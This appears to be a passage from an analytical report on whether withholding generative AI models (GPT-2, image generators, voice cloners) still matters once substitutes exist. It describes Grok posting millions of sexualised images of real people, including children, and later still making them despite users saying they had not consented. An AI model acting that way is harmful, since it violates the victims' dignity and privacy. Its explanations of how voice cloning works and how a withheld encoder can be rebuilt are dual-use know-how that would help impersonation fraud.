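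OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from two rounds of the Cornell research. In August it reported that 72 percent of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it said the new credibility scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because they were only slightly higher than those of the 774M version. The August comparison was with human journalists, but by November staged release had raised the baseline, so the last step looked small next to a model OpenAI had published three months earlier.

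Misuse also depends on how easily people can adapt a model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They then had each version complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The outputs mostly took on the vocabulary and positions of their sources, but there were lapses. For example, the white supremacist version produced a passage attacking Christianity, perhaps because one of the manifestos in its training data quoted such arguments to rebut them. The experiment showed that GPT-2 could be adapted, but not whether it was better or worse than a copy. Matching vocabulary also doesn't reliably indicate whether propaganda would persuade anyone.

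Solaiman and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to compare two models' potential for misuse when their strengths differed. Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, but GPT-2's broader training might have made it easier to misuse in other ways. CTRL let users choose a style, such as that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Solaiman and colleagues suggested comparing how much time and expertise a person would need, with and without each model, to produce a given amount of text of a given quality. This measure is closer to what matters to an attacker than any of the scores above.

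The last measure was how easily software could recognise the text. A simple detector was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74 percent for the largest, where guessing would score 50. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95 percent on the largest, which is too low to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9 percent accuracy or better.

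A copy that writes no better than the original could still be more useful to a spammer, because detectors built for the original might miss its text. Facebook researchers found that detectors became much less accurate on text from models with different training data.

### Whether the copies caused the full release

In its November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that others had published larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

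OpenAI was explaining here why it had kept to its schedule, not denying that rivals had influenced the decision. Larger public models could have been a reason to abandon the remaining stages and publish at once. The announcement leaves open whether they also made OpenAI more comfortable with the last stage. Staged release was also not quite the original plan. In February OpenAI had said only that it was withholding the model and would discuss the strategy again in six months. It first described a staged release in May.

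The public copies probably did not trigger the release. In August, before anyone had published a 1.5B model, OpenAI already expected to release its own within a few months. OpenGPT-2 and CTRL then appeared, and OpenAI released its model roughly on schedule. Its other reasons, the small gain in credibility and the lack of strong evidence of misuse, would have applied without any copies.

Still, replication mattered to OpenAI. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, and motivated people could reproduce the rest. A senior member of OpenAI, given the pseudonym Cameron, told Shevlane that the prevalence of similar models had contributed to the final decision. Cameron also recalled that in January 2019, before OpenAI had announced anything, staff saw a Google post about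 generating "realistic, long articles" and became convinced that others would soon raise the subject and that OpenAI should frame it first.

The expectation of copies influenced OpenAI from the beginning, and their arrival probably made the full release easier, though no public evidence shows that it changed the date. Outside observers drew a stronger connection. Before the end of August, some researchers said that replications had made the withholding pointless, and The Decoder, a technology news site, later inferred that the alternatives were probably part of the reason for the full release.

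### The argument over the delay

Critics predicted from the start that GPT-2 would be copied. The day after the February announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard estimated that training the full model would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) expected a replication to take at least a couple of months. Both estimates held up well, as OpenGPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train and appeared after six months.

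Howard thought the extra time was valuable. But the most dangerous users he could imagine were governments trying to sway elections. They could easily afford to build their own model, while small organisations that might help defend against them could not. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" and did not fully endorse this argument for release.

Zellers was more certain, telling Shevlane that the biggest danger was *not* releasing such models, since researchers who could not study them would have no answer when attackers built better ones. Vanya Cohen, who built OpenGPT-2 with Gokaslan, similarly argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that the precedent might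 make it more acceptable for private laboratories to keep data and code secret, which they already had commercial reasons to do. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called withholding unnecessary for safety and bad for progress. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

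OpenAI agreed that releasing a model could help defenders but pointed out that it also enabled misuse and that detectors could fail. It had tried to get some of the benefit without the risk by giving four research institutions access to the larger models and publishing a large collection of the models' outputs. Its own experiments weakened the claim that defenders needed the generator itself, because a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, consistently did better than one based on a GPT-2 model of similar size.

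Clark answered that researchers would someday have to handle much more consequential systems and would need precedents to learn from. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, partly agreed. She thought staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might be useful for future projects.

OpenAI claimed only that withholding GPT-2 would gain time. The ease of copying the model would be a strong objection if OpenAI had claimed it could keep GPT-2 from determined attackers. Shevlane judged the policy a partial success because a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months before downloading a comparable model. Researchers used those months to study detection and credibility. The benefit to the public is harder to establish, since it seems hardly anyone was about to misuse the model.

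### What became of the fear

By November 2019, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no sign that they were building tools to do it. It cautioned that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals well. Few developers copied OpenAI's staged release. According to The Decoder, the industry instead settled on adding safeguards to models before releasing them.

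Looking back on the decision in 2024, Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, compared forecasting harm to trading in financial markets, where someone may be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, a research group that publishes large language models. In *Why release a large language model*, EleutherAI called limiting their availability "a misguided attempt at security".

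GPT-2 itself eventually became quick and cheap to reproduce. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reported in a post quoted by Willison that he could spend about three hours and $73 training a model that beat GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. He estimated that OpenAI had spent $43,000 training the original.

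## Is the copy within reach? Image generators since 2021

Running the public copies of GPT-2 took some programming, so a spammer without technical skills had little use for them. Whether people can easily use a copy, and not just whether one exists, matters even more with image generators, because people with no technical skill can do serious harm with them, for example by making a fake nude from a stranger's photograph.

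### What makes a tool available

How available a tool is depends on its price, the hardware it needs, the skill it takes, the safeguards that limit it, and its exposure, meaning how many people come across it in the course of ordinary use. These combined very differently in three systems:

| | DALL·E 2, late July 2022 | Stable Diffusion on one's own computer, late August 2022 | Grok's account on X, 1 January 2026 |
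|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Some free credits each month, then $15 for 115 requests | Free | Free |
| Hardware | Any computer with a browser | A graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory | Any device that runs X |
| Skill | Describing a picture | Installing the software, then describing a picture | Replying to a post |
| Safeguards | Filters, content rules and human review | Almost none | Weak |
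| Exposure | People invited from a waiting list | People who went looking for it | Anyone reading X |

A determined offender can pay for the tool, buy a graphics card and learn to install the software. Those barriers mainly stop people who act on a whim, and one high barrier stops most of them. Exposure doesn't affect people already searching for a tool, but it affects how many people think of using one. Exposure, price, hardware and skill affect marginal risk mostly by changing the number of attempts, while safeguards mostly change how many succeed. A developer that calls a capability "already available" therefore has to specify who can use it.

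### DALL-E and its waiting list

OpenAI announced the first DALL-E, which drew pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021. It withheld the model and offered a controlled demonstration on its website, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts DALL-E for generating images from text*. The company acknowledged that such systems could affect society broadly and planned to study bias and the consequences for some professions.

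Outside developers built a small open imitation, DALL·E mini, later renamed Craiyon. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release* recalled that an easy-to-use browser demo brought it to a mass audience. By July 2022 its pictures were flooding social media, but *2022 was the year text to image AI went mainstream* described them as relatively crude. Almost anyone could use Craiyon, but it was a poor substitute for someone who wanted a convincing fake photograph.

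DALL·E 2, which OpenAI unveiled in April 2022, could produce convincing images. OpenAI had removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data, and in February it had invited about 25 outside researchers to look for dangers. The Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2022) reported that the researchers saw targeted harassment, bullying and exploitation as a main concern. They advised OpenAI to stop users from generating or uploading realistic faces.

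OpenAI took only part of that advice. It restricted the editing of uploaded faces but let the model generate realistic ones. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, explained to the Post that removing this feature would have kept the company from learning how to offer it safely. OpenAI told early users not to share realistic faces on social media.

OpenAI also controlled how many people could use the system. The preview began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. On 18 May, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). On 20 July, it promised to invite a million more over the coming weeks and introduced prices (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022).

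In a document on the model's risks, quoted in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI warned that even a harmless preview of it could lead others to invest more in similar technology.

### Google's refusal

Google announced two comparable systems, Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June, and released neither. Google Research wrote on the Imagen project page that it was concerned about misuse and had decided not to release code or demonstrations "at this time". It planned to look for a way to let outsiders examine such models without giving everyone unrestricted access. The Post reported that Google was also concerned about harassment and misinformation.

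Bias was another reason. The Decoder reported that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes, and that Google did not want to release it without further safeguards. In *How AI creates photorealistic images from text*, Google also admitted that neither model could reliably draw a specific number of objects, such as ten apples.

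A rival's release weakens some of these reasons more than others. If people can make harassing pictures with another company's generator, withholding Imagen protects fewer victims. But a company that doesn't want its own product to show every lawyer as a white man still has a reason to withhold it after a rival releases a biased model.

Google was slower than its rivals to release an image generator, and the arrival of an open model did not make it drop its restrictions at once, though it may still have felt pressure from competitors. It sold access to Imagen to business customers in 2023 and released Imagen 2 to the general public in February 2024, partly through its Bard chatbot. By then, anyone with a suitable computer had been able to download a capable image generator for about 17 months.

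### The open release of Stable Diffusion

That downloadable generator was Stable Diffusion. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led its development, with support from the start-up Stability AI and several open research communities. In August 2022 its makers first gave the weights to researchers who asked for them, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. On 22 August they released the weights to the public.

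Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL·E 2 was that "they released the whole thing". People could try Stable Diffusion free on a website or run it themselves with no company monitoring their use. It needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever*. Many gamers owned a graphics card with that much memory, but most people with an ordinary laptop did not.

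Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, expected some misuse. "A percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity," he said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. He thought it was paternalistic to distrust everyone else and argued that open access would let the community develop countermeasures. Within weeks, the Post found, somebody complained on the project's chat server about pictures of the climate activist Greta Thunberg in a bikini. Stability AI released technology to block unsafe images, but people running their own copy could leave it out.

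Stable Diffusion was not a complete substitute for what OpenAI was restricting. On 11 August Esser was still working on versions for inpainting (replacing part of an existing picture), which is the obvious way to put a real person's face into a new scene. The model could generate pictures freely when it became public, but its makers had not yet finished a good inpainting tool.

### Whether rivals made OpenAI loosen its limits

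OpenAI relaxed three of its restrictions in the months around the release of Stable Diffusion:

| Change in 2022 | Reason OpenAI gave | Rival generators open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| June: users may share realistic faces | Partly, confidence that it could step in if something went wrong | Craiyon, with crude pictures |
| 19 September: users may upload and edit faces | Better filters and detection, and requests from users | Midjourney since July, Stable Diffusion since August |
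| 28 September: no more waiting list | Better safety systems, after learning from real use | The same |

Midjourney and Stable Diffusion both launched publicly after the June change, so their launches cannot have caused it. OpenAI could have been anticipating them, but Murati did not give that as a reason.

The September changes better fit the theory of competitive pressure. OpenAI allowed face editing four weeks after the open release of Stable Diffusion and dropped the waiting list nine days later. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Stable Diffusion, which had almost no safety filters. The Post wrote that upstarts had weakened OpenAI's ability to lead by example.

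OpenAI gave a different explanation for the decision. In an email quoted by Gizmodo, it told users that many of them missed using DALL-E to try out outfits and hairstyles, and that a reconstructive surgeon had used it to help patients visualise results. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* quoted OpenAI as saying that a better safety system now limited the potential harm from deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). Neither the published excerpts from the email nor OpenAI's announcement ending the waiting list, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), mentions a rival. An artist who worked as OpenAI's community liaison told the Post that the company was finally listening to users who disliked its rules.

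OpenAI had also started opening the system before Stable Diffusion came out. It promised the million invitations a month earlier, and by late September DALL·E had 1.5 million users. Dropping the waiting list was a natural next step with or without a rival. Midjourney's influence is harder to rule out, because it opened to the public in July, the same month as the million invitations. A timeline in the waiting-list announcement puts that expansion in June, but OpenAI's post about it is dated 20 July, after Midjourney had opened.

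OpenAI wrote that it had made its filters more robust, but its announcement gave no error rates, so the claim was hard for outsiders to check. A Post reporter uploaded and edited well-known pictures of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose faces should have triggered a warning. The safeguards may have improved a great deal since April even though they still let such requests through.

OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (3 November 2022) reported that more than three million people were using DALL·E to make over four million images a day. At that volume, even filters that rarely fail let many harmful pictures through. If one request in 10,000 were abusive and got past them, users would make 400 abusive images a day.

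### OpenAI's looser rules of March 2025

OpenAI relaxed its image rules again in March 2025, when it built a new generator into ChatGPT. Users could now depict adult public figures who had not asked to be excluded, and could include hateful symbols in educational or neutral contexts.

Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company was moving from blanket refusals towards rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. She argued that employees of an AI company should not be the arbiters of what people may create. Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had been producing pictures of named politicians since August 2024, so OpenAI was not the first to allow such pictures. But Jang argued from users' freedom, and her argument would have been the same without Grok.

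OpenAI kept safeguards around the wider range of pictures. The safety documentation for *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes the later version of these safeguards. Automatic classifiers check the request, any picture the user uploads, and the finished image before the user sees it. Because so many people use ChatGPT, these checks prevent much of the misuse.

### Grok's images on X

On 29 December 2025 the social network X, which xAI owned, gave users a simple way to alter real photographs with Grok. They could ask Grok's public account to put a person in a bikini or remove the person's clothes, and it would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

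Tools for making such pictures had existed for years, including the Telegram bot that Kapoor and colleagues described. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. So the capability was already available in December 2025.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. Three groups estimated how many of Grok's pictures were sexual:

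| Who counted | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to about 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65 percent, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53 percent |

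The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, extrapolated from its sample to an estimated total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The AI Forensics figure comes from Computer Weekly, which also reported that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women.

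The percentages differ partly because they are based on different definitions. The Center counted pictures showing swimwear or underwear as well as sexual positions, so its three million includes pictures far milder than pornography. It also did not limit the count to real people who had not consented. The *Times* had two AI models sort the images, then checked a selection by hand. It called its estimate conservative.

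The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and from these estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, without counting any errors in judging a person's age. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converted the estimate into one such image every 41 seconds.

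### What the platform added

The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the *Times* that earlier "nudifying" tools had lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. X users did not have to look for a tool, install anything or pay. Every picture Grok posted also showed other users what the tool could do. This helps explain why the trend grew so quickly even though the capability was old.

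Publishing the images added a separate harm. Somebody who makes a fake nude on a home computer may keep it private, but Grok posted its pictures on the network that the victims and their friends used. Some of the women were celebrities, and others appeared to be ordinary users. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised picture of herself.

The increase in images does not show exactly how much misuse the platform caused. X had introduced its editing feature only two days before Musk's post, so the effects of the feature and the publicity are hard to separate. Some users might have made similar pictures elsewhere if Grok had refused. Conger and colleagues reported that the images in the burst outnumbered the collections of deepfakes on other websites, but those collections leave out whatever people made and never posted.

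Still, most of the users probably had not switched from other tools. When X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, the number of images fell significantly, although specialised tools remained easy to find. Outrage and fading novelty probably contributed to the fall, and the price presumably did too. Many people who would make an abusive picture with one free reply will not pay for a subscription or search for another website to do it.

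Wide exposure did not have to lead to abuse on this scale. ChatGPT also has a huge audience, but OpenAI checks the images it generates before users see them. Most nudifying websites have few safeguards, but people must seek them out. xAI combined weak safeguards with a large social network. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

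Those choices may have suited the company commercially. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, celebrated the highest engagement in the platform's history, without mentioning the pictures. The high engagement gave xAI a reason to be slow to fix its safeguards, but does not prove that it weakened them to attract traffic.

### xAI's changes and the regulators

After restricting the feature to subscribers, X announced that users could no longer ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates this change to 14 January. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private, so the company had reduced exposure more than it had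 removed the capability.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-made content still on the Grok platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users told it those people had not consented.

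Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. The British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened its investigation on 12 January. Three days later it called X's new measures "a welcome development" but kept investigating. By October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached a decision, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has less power over the private route that X left open. It warned that current law restricts action against standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

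The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks from their own services, whatever tools exist elsewhere. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission was still investigating in December 2026.

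A separate EU ban on nudifying tools took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making nudified images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). So the ban applies to general-purpose image generators as well as specialised sites.

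That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudifying websites were still online in the EU, according to research reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in total in October. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop such tools from spreading. If those companies keep the tools out of app stores and advertisements, fewer people will come across them, even while the websites stay up.

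## Does withholding still matter when substitutes are common? Voice cloning

Between 2022 and 2024, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each built a system that could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of audio, and each withheld it from the public. Other cloning tools were available throughout that period and kept improving. Voice cloning is therefore a test of what withholding can achieve when a company cannot keep the capability scarce.

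### How a system copies a voice

The usual method dates from January 2023, when *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described Microsoft's VALL-E. The system first turns sound into numbers using a codec, a program that compresses audio. The codec cuts speech into 75 slices a second and describes each slice with eight codes, so ten seconds of speech becomes 6,000 codes. The first code for each slice captures broad properties such as who is speaking, and the other seven add finer detail.

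Microsoft's researchers then trained a model on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. The model learned to predict the next code from a text and the codes so far, much as GPT-2 learned to predict the next word. Since one person usually reads a whole recording, a good prediction continues in the same voice.

To clone a voice, the user supplies a three-second clip, a transcript of it, and the text to be spoken. One model treats the clip as the start of a recording and predicts the first code of each slice that follows. A second model fills in the other seven codes, and the codec turns the codes back into sound. When the researchers ran the first model without the clip, an automatic score for how closely the voice matched fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

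OpenAI's Voice Engine instead starts with random noise and gradually removes it until the result sounds like the sampled speaker reading the text. But it also needs no training on that speaker. Willison (2024), in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, compared the short sample to a prompt.

This makes it easier to impersonate many people. Earlier systems often needed studio recordings or extra training for each new voice, which might be worthwhile for imitating one celebrity but not for phoning a hundred families. With the newer systems, the developer does the expensive training once, and a fraudster then needs only a short clip of each voice, perhaps from a social media video, and a little computing time. VALL-E also copied the emotion in the clip and the echo of the room, which would help someone fake a call from a frightened relative.

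VALL-E can imitate a voice from three seconds of audio, but the imitation is closer with ten. On a collection of speakers with varied accents, its similarity score rose from 0.382 to 0.484 with the longer sample.

### What Microsoft and Meta kept back

A public substitute for VALL-E existed in January 2023, but it was clearly worse. Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with YourTTS, a cloning model that anyone could already download, by asking listeners to rate how much each result resembled the real speaker on a scale from 1 to 5. YourTTS scored 3.45, VALL-E 4.38, and real recordings of the same people 4.5.

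That month the start-up ElevenLabs also opened a commercial voice-cloning service, which people could use without running a model themselves. Within days the company acknowledged that people were misusing it, and it soon limited cloning to paying customers.

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could clone a voice from only two seconds of audio and generate speech in six languages. Meta withheld the model and the code "because of the potential risks of misuse", but published audio samples, a paper explaining the method, and a description of a detector for Voicebox's output.

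Microsoft was less explicit about its reasons. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company had withheld VALL-E because people could misuse it to simulate voices. Wang and colleagues warned that someone might use VALL-E to impersonate a speaker or fool a voice identification system, but they didn't say that this was why Microsoft had withheld it. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, June 2024) called the improved version "purely a research project," said Microsoft had no plans to put it into a product or widen access, and listed the same dangers a few sentences later. Fear of misuse was probably part of the reason, though companies also leave many research prototypes unreleased because they have no product in mind.

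Chen and colleagues said that VALL-E 2 was the first system of its kind to reach "human parity", a claim they limited to two standard collections of recorded speech. In their test, 20 listeners rated its imitations as closer to the sample than other real recordings of the same person, by 4.61 to 4.13. The imitations could score higher because people vary from one recording to the next, while the system imitates one particular clip.

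### Downloadable models catch up

Both companies had published their methods. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, someone started a public project to rebuild Voicebox on the day Meta announced it. The last recorded change to the code came three days later, and there is no sign that the project produced a working model.

Other developers did produce comparable systems. *MegaTTS 3* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) collects results for several of them on the same standard set of English audiobook recordings. In the table, the automatic similarity score has a maximum of 1, and the error rate is the share of words that speech recognition software got wrong when transcribing the cloned speech.

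| System | Access | Similarity | Word errors | Listeners' rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | – | 0.68 | 1.94% | 3.92 |
| Voicebox | Withheld | 0.64 | 2.03% | 3.81 |
| VALL-E 2 | Withheld | 0.64 | 2.44% | – |
| CosyVoice | Downloadable | 0.62 | 2.24% | 3.93 |
| MaskGCT | Downloadable | 0.69 | 2.63% | – |
| F5-TTS | Downloadable | 0.66 | 1.96% | 3.96 |

The small differences mean little, particularly since Jiang and colleagues took VALL-E 2's scores from Microsoft's paper and got Voicebox's from its makers. But the withheld systems show no advantage over the downloadable ones, all of which had appeared by the end of 2024. About 16 months after Meta announced Voicebox, F5-TTS matched or beat it on all three measures.

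The test used recordings of people reading books aloud in English. The scores don't measure how a cloned voice sounds over a bad telephone line or when crying, which might matter more to a fraudster. Still, anyone arguing in 2025 that Voicebox was too dangerous to publish would have needed to explain what it could do that F5-TTS could not.

By 2026 the open models were also easy to use. Qwen3-TTS, from the Chinese company Alibaba, clones a voice from three seconds of audio and speaks ten languages. Its licence allows commercial use, and the larger version is a 4.5-gigabyte download. In *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, Willison cloned his own voice with a free browser demo. He concluded that anyone with a suitable graphics card, or just a browser, could now clone a voice.

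### Voice Engine's one missing feature

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model powered ChatGPT's voice feature from September 2023 and a paid speech service for developers from November. The speech service offered six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording of a professional actor. Customers could have any text read aloud in these voices. OpenAI withheld only the ability to supply a recording of somebody else.

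OpenAI began testing the feature with a few partners in late 2023 and described it publicly on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. One partner used it to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice. Doctors at the Lifespan health system in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, working from the audio of a video she had recorded for a school project.

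The partners had to get explicit, informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not impersonate anyone without permission or let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio so that it could trace the source of a recording, and it monitored how the partners used the tool.

OpenAI said it went no further because of the risk of misuse, which it described as "especially top of mind in an election year". Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* pointed out that the US Federal Communications Commission had made AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal the month before. Speech Technology's *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now* reported that OpenAI had been "all set" to release the tool but pulled back. OpenAI's own posts describe a cautious preview and do not mention a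 cancelled launch.

Neither post treats rivals' products as a reason to release the feature or to keep waiting, although such products were easy to find. Willison had already made a good clone from a short clip with ElevenLabs. OpenAI thought any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. These safeguards are no less sensible if a competitor ignores them.

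OpenAI published no similarity scores or error rates for Voice Engine, so outsiders could compare it with other tools only by listening to the samples OpenAI chose.

### From Voice Engine to Custom Voices

OpenAI's Voice Engine cloning feature was still in limited preview in March 2025, according to Best of AI's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025), a summary of a TechCrunch report. In December 2025, Salama's *Updates for developers building with voice* (2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, a product for companies that wanted a distinctive voice for their customer service or brand. OpenAI still limited it to eligible customers.

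OpenAI has kept that limit in 2026. An approved customer must upload two recordings of the same speaker, one with the voice sample and one with a fixed sentence of consent. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the voices don't match. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. Any developer can create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm adult with a mid-range pitch", but may not ask for an imitation of a named person.

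OpenAI does not say in its documentation whether Custom Voices runs on Voice Engine or a successor. This hardly matters to a potential victim, because Custom Voices, like the system OpenAI showed in 2024, can generate new speech in a person's voice from a short recording. OpenAI now sells this capability, but only to businesses it has approved.

Rivals offer voice cloning on different terms. xAI's *Custom Voices* lets customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes and create 30 voices for free. xAI's guide doesn't mention recorded consent, though sign-up might ask for some confirmation. The service is open only to users in the United States outside Illinois, probably because that state has a strict biometric data law that covers voiceprints. Google's Gemini API also offers cloning, under the name *Voice replication*.

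| System | Who can clone a voice | Sample | Languages | Check on consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine preview (2024) | A few partners | 15 seconds | Several, including Swahili | Partners must get explicit consent |
| OpenAI Custom Voices (2026) | Approved businesses | 10 to 60 seconds | Consent script in 16 languages | Matching recording of the speaker's consent |
| xAI Custom Voices (2026) | US customers outside Illinois | Up to 120 seconds, ideally over 90 | Not listed | No recorded consent in the guide |
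| Qwen3-TTS (2026) | Anyone | 3 seconds | 10 | None that its makers can enforce |

Companies that ask for longer voice samples are usually selling to customers who can record good ones, so the requirement does not necessarily mean their technology is weaker. A fraudster, by contrast, has to use whatever audio the victim has left online.

OpenAI widened access after capable substitutes had been public for years, so their existence did not force it to act quickly. They may have made the company more comfortable with selling the feature, but it has not said so. OpenAI also kept its own checks, even though cloning was easy elsewhere. This put it between withholding the capability and giving it to everyone, a position it could defend even with Qwen3-TTS readily available.

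### The part ByteDance kept back

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tried to publish a voice model while withholding the ability to clone strangers' voices. It released the model, MegaTTS 3, on 22 March 2025, according to the software directory AIbars. MegaTTS 3 scored 0.71 for similarity on the test in the table above, higher than any system listed there.

ByteDance left out the encoder, the component that converts a recording into the numbers the rest of the model works with. According to the model's Hugging Face page, this was "for security issues". Users could generate speech in voices that ByteDance had already converted. To add another voice, they had to submit a clip of less than 24 seconds, and ByteDance would send back the converted file if the clip passed its checks. Researchers could therefore study almost the whole system while ByteDance decided which voices could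 be used with it.

The weakness of this plan is that outsiders can learn a lot about the missing part from the published ones. MegaTTS 3 includes a decoder, which turns the numbers back into sound. In principle, an outsider can feed the decoder many sets of numbers, keep the sound that each produces, and train a new encoder to turn those sounds into numbers. Jiang and colleagues had also described the encoder's design in their paper.

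A user called ACoderPassBy produced a working substitute encoder, though the method is unclear. Hugging Face's public demonstration, *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, credits this unofficial encoder with making cloning possible. By about July 2025 anyone could also download drbaph's *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*, a 4.4-gigabyte package that included the missing part. ByteDance's restriction therefore lasted four months at most.

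The failure of the restriction on MegaTTS 3 probably did little harm, because F5-TTS and other downloadable models already cloned voices nearly as well. The makers of the demonstration described MegaTTS 3 as "by no means the best voice cloning solution". For the same reason, the restriction had not protected many people while it lasted.

Still, ByteDance's restriction worked better than Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice, which a user had already copied. ByteDance withheld a part from the start, so outsiders first had to rebuild it. To make such a restriction last, developers would need to withhold a part that outsiders can't work out from everything else the developers publish.

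### What the fraud figures leave out

It would be hard to tell from official statistics whether one company's restraint had prevented much fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024. That total covers impersonation of banks, government offices, companies and relatives by telephone, text message or email, with no separate figure for calls that used a cloned voice.

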